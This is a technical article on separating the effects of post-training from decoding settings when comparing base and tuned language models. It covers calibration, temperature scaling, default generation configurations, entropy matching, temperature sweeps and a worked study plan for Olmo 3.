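A plot of the tuned model's log-odds against the base model's shows the pattern clearly. If tuning only sharpened the preferences, the points lie on a straight line through zero with slope $1/T$. A slope of 1.67, for example, corresponds to a temperature of 0.6. Where the two log-odds have opposite signs, tuning has reversed the preference. If most points lie above the line by a similar amount, tuning has made one kind of option more likely everywhere, as it might with list markers.

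The strong correlation that Bai and colleagues found across occupations is consistent with sharpening, although they compared the effect of gender on each occupation rather than the model's order of preference among occupations. Reinhart and colleagues' rates can't settle the question because they combine choices made in many different contexts.

Small samples can create false reversals. With 100 samples per choice, a model that prefers an option 55% of the time will appear to prefer the other one in about one test in seven. Using exact probabilities avoids this. The choices should also be between single tokens. A behaviour that can start in many ways, like the refusals above, can become more or less common than its alternative without any token changing rank.

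If two models rank tokens in a different order, a lower token temperature alone can't explain the difference. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses still could, since it reversed the order of the first tokens in the earlier example with A and B. To rule that out too, a researcher can check whether the two models rank a fixed set of complete responses differently.

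## Comparing calibration

Training that sharpens a model's preferences also makes it more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Base models are often close to calibrated, while tuned models often are not. But researchers measure confidence in several ways, and some of the results depend on the decoding settings.

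### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

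A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often add a measure of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and separation.

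### Three sources of confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability of the answer token, such as "B", directly from the model, so the sampling temperature doesn't affect it. The researcher can still divide the answer logits by a temperature afterwards, a standard correction for miscalibration called temperature scaling. Because this changes only the reported confidence, even a high temperature can't make the model's text incoherent.

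For open-ended questions, a researcher can sample several answers and use the share that match the most common answer as the model's confidence. The sampling temperature directly changes this share.

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing "80%". Temperature can change the number in any one response but may barely change the average. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) sampled a model's forecasts at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Agreement fell from 66% to 30%. Up to a temperature of about 1.6, however, average stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy per response stayed at about 37%. Stated confidence was therefore too high by a similar amount throughout that range, whereas the overconfidence implied by agreement varied with temperature.

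### How sampling settings change agreement

Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer 100 two-choice questions, and each model's preferred answer is right on 80 of them. At $T = 1$, the base model gives its preferred answer 80% of the time and the tuned model 95% of the time. The table shows agreement over many samples and, in brackets, its difference from the most common answer's 80% accuracy.

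| Setting | Base: agreement | Tuned: agreement |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 67% (−13) | 81% (+1) |
| T = 1 | 80% (0) | 95% (+15) |
| T = 0.7 | 88% (+8) | 99% (+19) |
| T = 0.5 | 94% (+14) | 99.7% (+20) |
| Greedy | 100% (+20) | 100% (+20) |

At $T = 1$, the base model is perfectly calibrated and the tuned model is overconfident by 15 points. At $T = 0.5$, both look overconfident, and under greedy decoding they look equally overconfident. At $T = 2$, the tuned model looks calibrated and the base model looks underconfident. The weights and the preferred answers are the same in every row, so the information stored in the models hasn't changed.

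Whether to raise or lower the temperature depends on how the model's errors are distributed across questions. If the base model instead gave the right answer 80% of the time on every question, its most common answer would always be right. Its 80% agreement would then understate the accuracy of that answer, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 would improve its calibration.

Truncation can have an even stronger effect. With top-p 0.7, if an answer's first token has a probability of at least 70% and determines the answer, every sample gives that answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) estimated answer probabilities from ten samples per question, using the default top-p settings of 0.7 for Anthropic's Claude models and 1.0 for OpenAI's GPT models. It found that the calibration of the Claude models' answer probabilities fell roughly between that of GPT-3.5 and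 GPT-4, but this ranking mixes differences between the models with differences between their settings.

Temperature scaling can't fully correct probabilities estimated from how often sampled answers agree. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is 100%, and it stays at 100% at any temperature applied afterwards.

The best sampling temperature for agreement varies. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) studies models that describe in words what another model represents internally. The temperature that gave the best calibration ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-8B to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. Choosing the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy gave a good value with only five labelled examples. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which tests models that evaluate other models' answers, calibration was worst at temperature 0 and best for most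 models at 0.7.

### Early evidence from tuned models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest base models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed the options with letters. Without the list, a model has to divide its probability between versions of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing one option with "none of the above" also made calibration much worse, so good calibration in base models depends on the question's format.

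In a quick additional experiment, they tested models that they had trained from these base models with RLHF. The tuned models looked badly calibrated, but applying a temperature of 2.5 to their answer probabilities largely fixed this on three different tests. With two options, a confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4:

$$99^{0.4} \approx 6.3, \qquad \frac{6.3}{6.3 + 1} \approx 86\%$$

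The same temperature lowers 90% to 71% and 60% to 54%. With four options, 99% falls further, to 76%, if the other three share the last 1% equally.

The repair fits the account in which tuning raises the original probabilities to a power. Kadavath and colleagues also compare it to the earlier finding that RLHF changed gender-bias scores much as a lower temperature would. They warn that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways no single temperature can repair.

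OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the problem widely known by showing that the model was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterward. Xiao and colleagues credit that report with first observing the effect, but Kadavath and colleagues had described it in 2022.

Tian and colleagues found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's answer probabilities. When they prompted tuned models to output a confidence score, the scores were often better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.078 for probabilities estimated from samples and 0.024 for the scores it output.

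A lower ECE didn't always mean more informative confidence. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on the same questions, stated confidence lowered ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but also lowered a measure of the model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, from 0.865 to 0.793. Stated confidence was closer to the right level overall but worse at identifying the questions the model would get right.

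### Why base models are calibrated at temperature 1

The answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways, so next-token probabilities don't directly measure a model's confidence in it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They call a model semantically calibrated if the share of responses in the largest group matches how often that group's answer is right. They ran more than 650 experiments on base and tuned models from four families, using trivia and mathematics questions.

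Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were not well calibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by how pretraining works. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If each question has two possible answers, its average loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) is

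$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining minimises this kind of loss, so it should make such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. It remains a conjecture that real pretraining makes all the easy adjustments.

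To make such an adjustment, a model has to be able to estimate roughly how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. This is plausible for a trivia question but not for a mathematics problem that the model has to work through. The results support this distinction, since base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. This happened because the most common answer was almost always right but received only a modest share of the samples. As described above, a lower sampling temperature would improve calibration in this situation.

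Pretraining computes the loss on probabilities at temperature 1, so this account gives no reason to expect calibration at other temperatures. A study that sampled every model at 0.6 to match settings would make a calibrated base model look overconfident when it answers directly. In the two-answer example, agreement would rise from 80% to 91%. Nakkiran and colleagues did not vary the temperature, so their results don't show how much a different temperature would reduce the tuned models' overconfidence.

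Nakkiran and colleagues expected SFT to preserve calibration more reliably than DPO or RL because only SFT minimises the same type of loss as pretraining. In their comparison of three models based on Mistral-7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. One model family is limited evidence for the explanation, but the result shows why lower entropy doesn't have to mean overconfidence. SFT can teach a model to write "Paris" instead of sometimes writing "It's Paris", which lowers entropy without changing the model's total probability of naming Paris.

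### Repairing a tuned model

Recent studies disagree on whether one temperature is enough to calibrate a tuned model. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of four tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and compared this with fine-tuning the models on 3,000 such questions and their answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods again on the same models and a similar set of questions. Four researchers worked on both papers. The table gives ECE on questions from the sources used for fitting.

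| Model | Xiao: untreated | Xiao: one temperature | Xiao: fine-tuned | Jin: one temperature | Jin: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.241 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.239 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.237 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.245 |

Xiao and colleagues found that a single temperature removed 42 to 60% of the calibration error and that fine-tuning removed more. Jin and colleagues found that a single temperature worked better than fine-tuning on every model they tested. Different methods of fitting the temperature may partly explain the disagreement. Xiao and colleagues minimised ECE on a validation set, while Jin and colleagues minimised the loss on the correct answers. Their fine-tuning settings and question sets also differed. A single temperature might therefore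 be able to reduce the Tulu model's error below the remaining 0.113.

In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a temperature without labelled answers by using the base model as a reference. Simply matching the tuned model's answer probabilities to the base model's lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU only from 10.8% to 10.3%. An earlier method that used only questions where both models chose the same answer reduced it to 7.8%.

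To find out why the two kinds of question differ, Luo and colleagues compared the models layer by layer. Where the models agreed on the answer, their predictions were similar in the intermediate layers, but the tuned model ended up more confident. Where they disagreed, their predictions split sharply at an intermediate layer. Matching the two models' confidence in the base model's answer would be a mistake on these questions, so Luo and colleagues instead matched how steadily each model's prediction developed over the layers after the split. They combined both kinds of matching to choose one temperature for the whole model.

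| Tuned model | ECE, untreated | ECE, temperature from the base model | ECE, temperature from labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

(Another table in the paper gives 23.8% for the untreated Qwen model, but it seems to repeat the Gemma figures by mistake.)

When Luo and colleagues fitted a single temperature to labelled answers, it removed 78 to 86% of the calibration error in these models. Most of the overconfidence on MMLU therefore comes from the scale of the logits, even though the tuned models sometimes choose different answers from their base models.

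### When a temperature doesn't transfer

A temperature fitted on one set of questions can worsen calibration on another. When Jin and colleagues fitted temperatures on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tested them on multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error rose in two models and fell in the other two. For the Tulu model, it rose from 0.178 to 0.251.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, had similar trouble when they fitted a single temperature on a version of Alpaca. It lowered Llama-2-7b-Chat's calibration error on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They argue that tokens containing an answer or fact make up only a small part of ordinary text, so a temperature fitted to all tokens mostly reflects the rest. These failures are weaker evidence against temperature scaling than they seem, because the fitting data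 differed from the test in format as well as subject. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 worked on three multiple-choice tests.

Xie and colleagues then trained a small additional network to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. This lowered the error to 0.125, although they trained the network on the same general instructions. The model's internal state therefore contains information about when its confidence is too high, and a single temperature can't use it.

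Even on the data used for fitting, a single temperature can reduce ECE to zero while leaving errors that cancel out. Suppose a model answers history and law questions with 95% confidence, but is right on 95% of the history questions and only 60% of the law questions. With equal numbers of each, a temperature of about 2.4 lowers every confidence to 77.5%, the overall accuracy, so ECE falls to zero. But the model is now underconfident on history and still overconfident on law. The Brier score falls from 0.205 to 0.174, whereas setting confidence to the accuracy in each subject would give 0.144.

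### Tasks with a known target distribution

Some requests call for a random answer, such as a number drawn from a given distribution. A model is calibrated on such a request if the frequencies of its outputs match the target distribution. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models to draw from 24 kinds of mathematical distribution and tested them on 12 other kinds. They drew 1,000 samples per request and measured how far the distribution of the samples was from the target. Fine-tuning reduced this distance by a median factor of two to four.

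They also varied the sampling temperature of the original models. No temperature matched fine-tuning on both the share of valid numbers and the fit to the target. Even when they chose the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, the original model beat both fine-tuned versions only for Qwen3-0.6B. This agrees with West and Potts's finding that a higher temperature didn't make tuned models choose integers evenly.

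Temperature never reorders a model's token probabilities, so it can't correct a model that prefers 7 to 4 when the target makes 4 more likely. Baldelli and colleagues call the original models "Base", but most had already been through post-training, so the result shows that temperature is not enough for these tuned models, but not whether post-training caused the problem. The fine-tuning in their study also generally lowered scores on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

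### Lost knowledge or changed scale?

If a single temperature removes a calibration gap, the gap is best described as a change of scale. The temperature doesn't change the order of the answers to each question, so it can't recover an answer that the model had lost. With two options per question, it also doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. The tuned model's probabilities must already have contained all the information needed to tell likely successes from likely failures.

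The change still matters to users, because someone who reads a tuned model's 99% as a real probability will rely on it too much. Temperature scaling helps only if someone applies it, and choosing the right temperature requires other information, such as labelled answers or the base model's probabilities. If each subject needs its own temperature, tuning has done more than change the scale, because the tuned model's probabilities alone no longer show how much to trust an answer in a new subject.

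Uniformly inflated confidence can't fully explain the early results on Llama-70B. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and accuracy on the questions where the model is most confident. The second measure depends on how the model ranks questions by confidence and how many it gets right, so inflating confidence uniformly would not change it. Either the tuned model ranked its answers less well or it got fewer of them right. Comparing the two models on questions that both got right or both got wrong would help tell which.

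## Designing a comparison that separates training from decoding

When a researcher doesn't specify decoding settings, the software fills in default values. Many of these come from generation_config.json, a file that developers publish with a model's weights. The files for a base model and its tuned version often differ, so a researcher who uses "the default settings" for both may be decoding them differently.

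### What the defaults compare

According to vLLM's documentation page *Generative Models*, vLLM applies this file when the user gives no sampling settings, unless the user asks for vLLM's own defaults. The text-generation pipeline in Hugging Face's Transformers library also reads the file unless the user overrides it, according to Alibaba's Qwen team. With either program, a user can run a model without seeing these values.

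The table shows the settings that two pairs of models would run with if a comparison used the developers' published values. The values for Qwen2.5-7B come from Qwen's configuration file, and those for its tuned version come from Qwen's example request. The Olmo 3 values come from Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* and from the Instruct model's card, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI.

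| Setting | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Olmo 3 7B base | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Greedy | Sampling | Sampling | Sampling |
| Temperature | – | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Top-p | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Top-k | – | Not given | Off | 50 |
| Repetition penalty | None | 1.05 | None | None |

With these settings, the Qwen base model uses greedy decoding, which tends to make it loop, while the tuned model samples with a repetition penalty. A difference in repetition between them would be almost useless as evidence about training.

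The defaults for a base model also depend on the program that runs it. Ai2's file for the base version of OLMo-2 7B sets no sampling values, and neither does the file for an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model, in a copy published by the LifeWiki Foundation. Without these values, Transformers decodes greedily and vLLM samples at temperature 1.0. The same difference may arise with the Qwen base model. Its file turns sampling off with a switch that works in Transformers, but vLLM users select greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0, and the file sets no temperature.

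Overriding one sampling setting can leave the others in place. In 2025, vLLM's server read a top-p of 0.001 and a top-k of 1 from the configuration file for Qwen2.5-VL. These settings leave only the most likely token, so changing the temperature had no effect. A researcher who varied only the temperature might have concluded that the model itself was insensitive to it.

The `generation_config.json` file can also determine when a model stops. *Qwen3.5-9B (+ generation_config.json)* is a copy of a Qwen model with only this file added. According to its publisher, the original lacks the file, so vLLM and similar programs stop generation at the end of a document but not at the end of a conversational turn, and the model keeps writing.

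Documentation is an imperfect substitute for the file itself because sources can disagree. Qwen's page on Transformers gives a default top-k of 2 for Qwen3, while NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, a copy of the model's card, gives 20. The card also warns against greedy decoding in reasoning mode because it can cause endless repetition.

Commercial interfaces also limit control over decoding. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, accepted only a temperature of 1. An older version of Google Cloud's documentation for Vertex AI describes an adjustable temperature, but its example applies top-p before temperature, the reverse of the order in many open programs. Such rules vary between models and change over time, and an interface could accept a value but ignore it. A researcher can check whether temperature has an effect by sending an open-ended prompt 20 times at both the lowest and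 highest permitted values and comparing the variety of the responses. These limits affect studies of post-training less than other studies because companies rarely offer the base version of a closed model.

### Six designs

| Design | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Matched settings | How do the outputs differ at this setting? | One value acts differently on flat and peaked distributions, so the gap may change at another setting |
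| Each model's recommended settings | What will users of each model get? | The settings differ as well as the training |
| Temperature 1 without truncation | How do samples from the models' own distributions differ? | Unlikely tokens can derail the base model, and the measures then describe broken text |
| Temperatures that equalise entropy | Do the models differ in more than their overall uncertainty? | The added entropy can go to bad tokens |
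| A full temperature sweep | Can one model combine quality and diversity in a way the other can't? | The answer depends heavily on the measure of quality |
| Both models score the same fixed texts | How do the probabilities differ before any decoding? | The choice of texts affects the answer, which also doesn't show what either model would write |

Matched settings are not necessarily neutral, because researchers often take them from the tuned model. Karouzos and colleagues ran all their Olmo 3 models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the values recommended for Instruct. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) lists 0.6 and 0.9 as the defaults for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the older Llama-3-70B and its tuned version tied on MMLU at those same values. Both studies tested the base model at settings suited to a tuned one.

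Comparing models at their recommended settings suits a buyer choosing between two products. But a base model's recommended settings may come only from a line of sample code. In Ai2's model card, the temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.7 appear in an example that continues the words "Language modeling is" for 100 tokens. When Ai2 tested the same model on programming problems, it set both temperature and top-p to 0.6.

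Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation works well for a one-word answer or a random number but badly for long texts such as stories. For the short outputs, the researcher can often compute exact probabilities instead of sampling.

### Equalising entropy

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on verifiable rewards. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with many attempts, the base models solved more problems at least once. The RL models' lower entropy could explain this, since a model that keeps trying the same approach gains little from extra attempts. The paper therefore also compared the models at matched entropy.

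To test that explanation, they raised the RL model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. At that temperature, the RL model did slightly better over many attempts than it had at 0.6, but still worse than the base model. Lower entropy therefore accounted for part of the difference. The rest could come from a change in which solutions the model prefers, or from extra entropy that went to useless tokens, as it did when West and Potts matched models on random numbers.

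Researchers also have to decide whether to match entropy per token or per complete response. If a base model writes 100 tokens at 1 nat each and a tuned model writes 300 at 1 nat each, their per-token entropy is equal, but the tuned model's complete responses have three times the entropy. Matching entropy per response would require a lower temperature for the tuned model and could reverse the result obtained by matching per token.

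Entropy can also be matched in the other direction, by lowering the base model's temperature until its entropy equals the tuned model's at temperature 1. This avoids the high temperatures that make unlikely tokens more common, although a base model at a low temperature may loop. If the gap between the models looks similar in both directions, neither problem is likely to be its main cause.

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) designed a decoding rule, *Mirostat*, that controls uncertainty while the model writes. It tracks the surprise of each chosen token, which is its negative log-probability, and adjusts how many candidates it keeps at the next step:

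$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,(S - \tau)$$

Here $S$ is the surprise of the last token, $\tau$ the target, $\eta$ the step size and $\mu$ a limit that determines how many tokens the rule keeps. With a target of 2, a step size of 0.1 and a last token whose surprise is 5, the limit falls by 0.3, so the next choice is more conservative. The limit rises after a run of predictable tokens.

Giving two models the same target makes their average surprise similar without a separate search for each temperature. But the rule works by removing unlikely tokens, so it can't raise a model's average surprise above that of plain sampling. The target therefore has to be low enough for the tuned model to reach, which may push the base model close to greedy decoding. The rule also removes fewer tokens after predictable passages, so a tuned model could become more likely to write an odd word after a standard heading.

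### Sweeping the temperature

A sweep runs each model at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity, with one point per temperature. Researchers can then compare the two curves without having to match the models' temperatures.

Comparing models at equal diversity once reversed a ranking of text generators. Several papers had reported that generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to write by trying to fool a second network that detects machine-made text, wrote better text than models trained to predict the next token. Those comparisons used temperature 1 for both and largely left out diversity. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2018) varied the temperature of both kinds of model. Lowering it improved the quality of the next-token models' text but reduced its diversity, and training had affected the GANs in a similar way. At equal diversity,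 the next-token models wrote better text than the GANs.

The same could happen with a base model and its tuned version, in either direction. The table shows invented results for stories. A judge decides whether each story is good, and diversity is the average distance between stories written for the same prompt.

| Temperature | Base: good stories | Base: diversity | Tuned: good stories | Tuned: diversity |
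|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35% | 0.24 | 86% | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0.34 | 85% | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 25% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.22 |
| 1.3 | 3% | 0.72 | 62% | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.80 | 28% | 0.52 |

At temperature 0.7, the tuned model has 41% of the base model's diversity. But at 1.3 it is as diverse as the base model is at 0.7, and 62% of its stories are good, compared with 40% of the base model's. By these numbers, training lowered diversity at every temperature but did not reduce the variety users could get at a given quality. At a diversity of about 0.5, the models have nearly the same share of good stories, and above that almost all of the base model's stories are bad.

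Incoherent stories can inflate both models' diversity scores at high temperatures, so a second plot should exclude them. The sweep also needs a fixed truncation rule, because adding top-p could raise the base model's curve much more than the tuned model's.

### Scoring the same texts

Base and post-trained models can both assign probabilities to a text that neither of them generated. The researcher feeds the text to each model and records the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position. Neither model generates anything, so there are no loops, stop failures or differences in length.

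This makes it possible to ask how much of the difference between two models a single temperature could remove. Let $p_t$ be the base model's distribution at position $t$ and $q_{t,T}$ the tuned model's at temperature $T$. The share that a temperature can remove is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\min_T \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_{t,T})}{\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_{t,1})}.$$

$R$ is 1 if tuning only sharpened the token probabilities, and may be close to 0 if tuning only reordered them. For the flat and peaked distributions in the earlier examples, whose top tokens had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.97, the divergence falls from 1.48 nats at $T = 1$ to 0.03 nats at $T = 6$, so $R$ is 0.98.

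A temperature of 6 would ruin real text by making thousands of bad tokens more likely. The calculation therefore has to cover the whole vocabulary, which would favour a much lower temperature and probably give a lower $R$. Even a high $R$ would only show how the distributions are related, and wouldn't be a reason to use that temperature for writing stories.

Human texts may be unlike anything the tuned model would write, and the tuned model's outputs may be unlike anything the base model would write. It is safer to score three sets of texts, one written by people and one generated by each model, and report the results for each set separately. Both models should also receive the same preceding text, including any chat template.

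### A study plan for Olmo 3

Suppose a researcher wants to know how post-training changed the accuracy and diversity of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They plan to compare the base model with the final Instruct model on 400 GSM8K problems and 400 WritingPrompts story prompts. Both datasets are reasonable choices because Karouzos and colleagues found that they overlap very little with Olmo 3's post-training data. HumanEval and five other tests overlapped by 7 to 30%, so a post-trained model might do well on them partly from memory.

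Each model gets every prompt both as plain text and in the Instruct model's chat template. The plain GSM8K prompt contains the same solved examples for both models. Comparing the two models on plain prompts shows the effect of the weights, and comparing Instruct with itself in the two formats shows the effect of the template. The base model may do badly in the template, as vLLM warns, but Olmo 3's base model has had some exposure to conversation. According to Ai2, question answering, written-out reasoning and instructions made up 28% of its 100 billion mid-training tokens. In vLLM, the chat function adds a template automatically and the generate function doesn't, so the function has to match the intended format.

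The grid covers temperatures 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, each without truncation and with top-p 0.95. It also includes the settings recommended for the two models, which are temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.7. The researcher explicitly turns off top-k and all penalties so that no configuration file can set them. With eight samples per prompt, the ten settings, two models and two formats produce 256,000 responses, or 128 million tokens at 500 tokens per response.

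Before the full run, the researcher generates a small batch and reads 25 outputs for each model, format and task at the lowest and highest temperatures, 400 in total. The researcher notes whether each output ended on its own, hit a stop string or reached the length limit, and whether the scorer extracted the answer that a person would. In the full run, the researcher should save outputs uncut and trim them afterwards, so that fixing a bad stop string doesn't require generating everything again.

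Eight samples per prompt may seem few, but adding prompts usually reduces the uncertainty more than adding samples. For accuracy measured on $N$ prompts with $K$ samples each, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is how much the true success rate varies between prompts and $\sigma_w$ how much results vary between samples for the same prompt. If these are 0.30 and 0.35, 200 prompts with 16 samples give a standard error of 2.2 points, and 400 prompts with 8 samples give 1.6 for the same number of responses. Treating all 3,200 responses as independent would give 0.8 points, which is much too small.

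Both models need the same number of samples when diversity is measured by the Vendi score or the share of distinct n-grams, because the expected values of these metrics change with the number of samples. The expected average distance between pairs of outputs does not. The share of distinct n-grams also depends on output length, so Guo, Shang and Clavel drew 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's outputs before counting the distinct ones.

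The number of attempts can change the result as much as a temperature can. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the usual estimate for a problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

so one set of samples gives the score for every $k$ up to $n$. Karouzos and colleagues report these scores for the programming problems of MBPP:

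| Attempts | Base | Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% | 37.8% | +13.9 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 48.9% | +3.9 |
| 10 | 50.9% | 51.7% | +0.8 |
| 16 | 54.0% | 53.2% | −0.8 |

With 500 problems, the last two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. The tuned model is more likely to succeed on a given attempt, but over 16 attempts the two models solve about the same number of problems. Faulty answer extraction may have lowered the base model's scores here, as it probably did on HumanEval. If so, the tuned model's real advantage is even smaller.

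To estimate the uncertainty of a gap, the researcher draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap from all the responses to those prompts. The researcher repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Both models' responses to a prompt stay together, so a hard prompt affects both sides of the comparison. The same procedure gives an interval for how much the gap changes from one decoding setting to another, which shows whether decoding is a confound. A grid with this many cells will contain some large gaps by chance, so the researcher should choose the main contrasts before looking at the results.

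### Reading the grid

The table shows three invented results from plain prompts without truncation. Each figure is the tuned model's score minus the base model's.

| Measure | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy, points | +4 | +9 | +31 | +52 | ±5 |
| Diversity of correct solutions | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.06 | ±0.02 |
| Distinct four-token sequences in stories, points | +22 | +5 | −6 | −11 | ±3 |

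The accuracy gap closes as the temperature falls. If it closes because the base model improves, most of the 31-point gap at temperature 1.0 comes from the base model sampling unlikely tokens, and only a small part from the tuned model being better at solving the problems. Training was still useful, since the tuned model doesn't need a low temperature. A gap that closed because the tuned model got worse, or because both models scored near zero, would mean something quite different, so a paper should always report both scores as well as their difference.

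Suppose the diversity of correct solutions ranges from 0.12 to 0.16 across the temperature grid for the base model and from 0.06 to 0.10 for the tuned model. The tuned model's highest value is then below the base model's lowest, so no choice of temperatures within the grid would close the gap. This would be good evidence that training had an effect that changing the token temperature can't undo, although it wouldn't rule out sharpening over whole responses.

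The last gap changes sign, so post-training makes vocabulary more varied at some temperatures and less varied at others. The likely cause is that the base model loops at 0.4 and writes more freely at 1.0. The researcher can check this by removing looped stories from both models' outputs. If the gap at 0.4 then disappears, loops caused it. Reporting only the average over the four temperatures, +2.5 points, would hide both effects.

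If the results with top-p 0.95 differ greatly from those without truncation, the gap between the models depends on the tail of unlikely tokens. If the result changes between the plain prompt and the template, the claim needs to specify the prompt format.

### What a paper has to report

Small ambiguities can make a comparison impossible to repeat. Guo, Shang and Clavel describe their decoding as nucleus sampling with t = 0.6 combined with top-k sampling with k = 0.9. Since k is a number of tokens, it can't be 0.9, so they presumably mean a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Even then, a reader can't tell which of the two the program applied first.

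To let others repeat a comparison between a base model and its tuned version, a paper should give:

- the exact checkpoints, and the name and version of the program that ran them
- the full prompt for each model, including solved examples, system prompt, template and any text that starts the reply
- temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p, even when they are off, and the order in which the program applies them
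- the formula and strength of any repetition penalty, how far back it looks and whether it counts the prompt
- the values that came from a configuration file
- end tokens, stop strings and the length limit, with the share of each model's outputs that ended in each way
- the rule for extracting answers and for handling empty, looped or unfinished outputs
- the number of prompts and of samples per prompt, and how the paper calculates its margins of error
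- whether diversity compares answers to the same prompt or to different prompts

Publishing the raw outputs also lets other researchers correct a scoring or trimming error without rerunning the models. They can't use those outputs to find out what would have happened at another temperature, which is a good reason to include at least a few settings in the original study.
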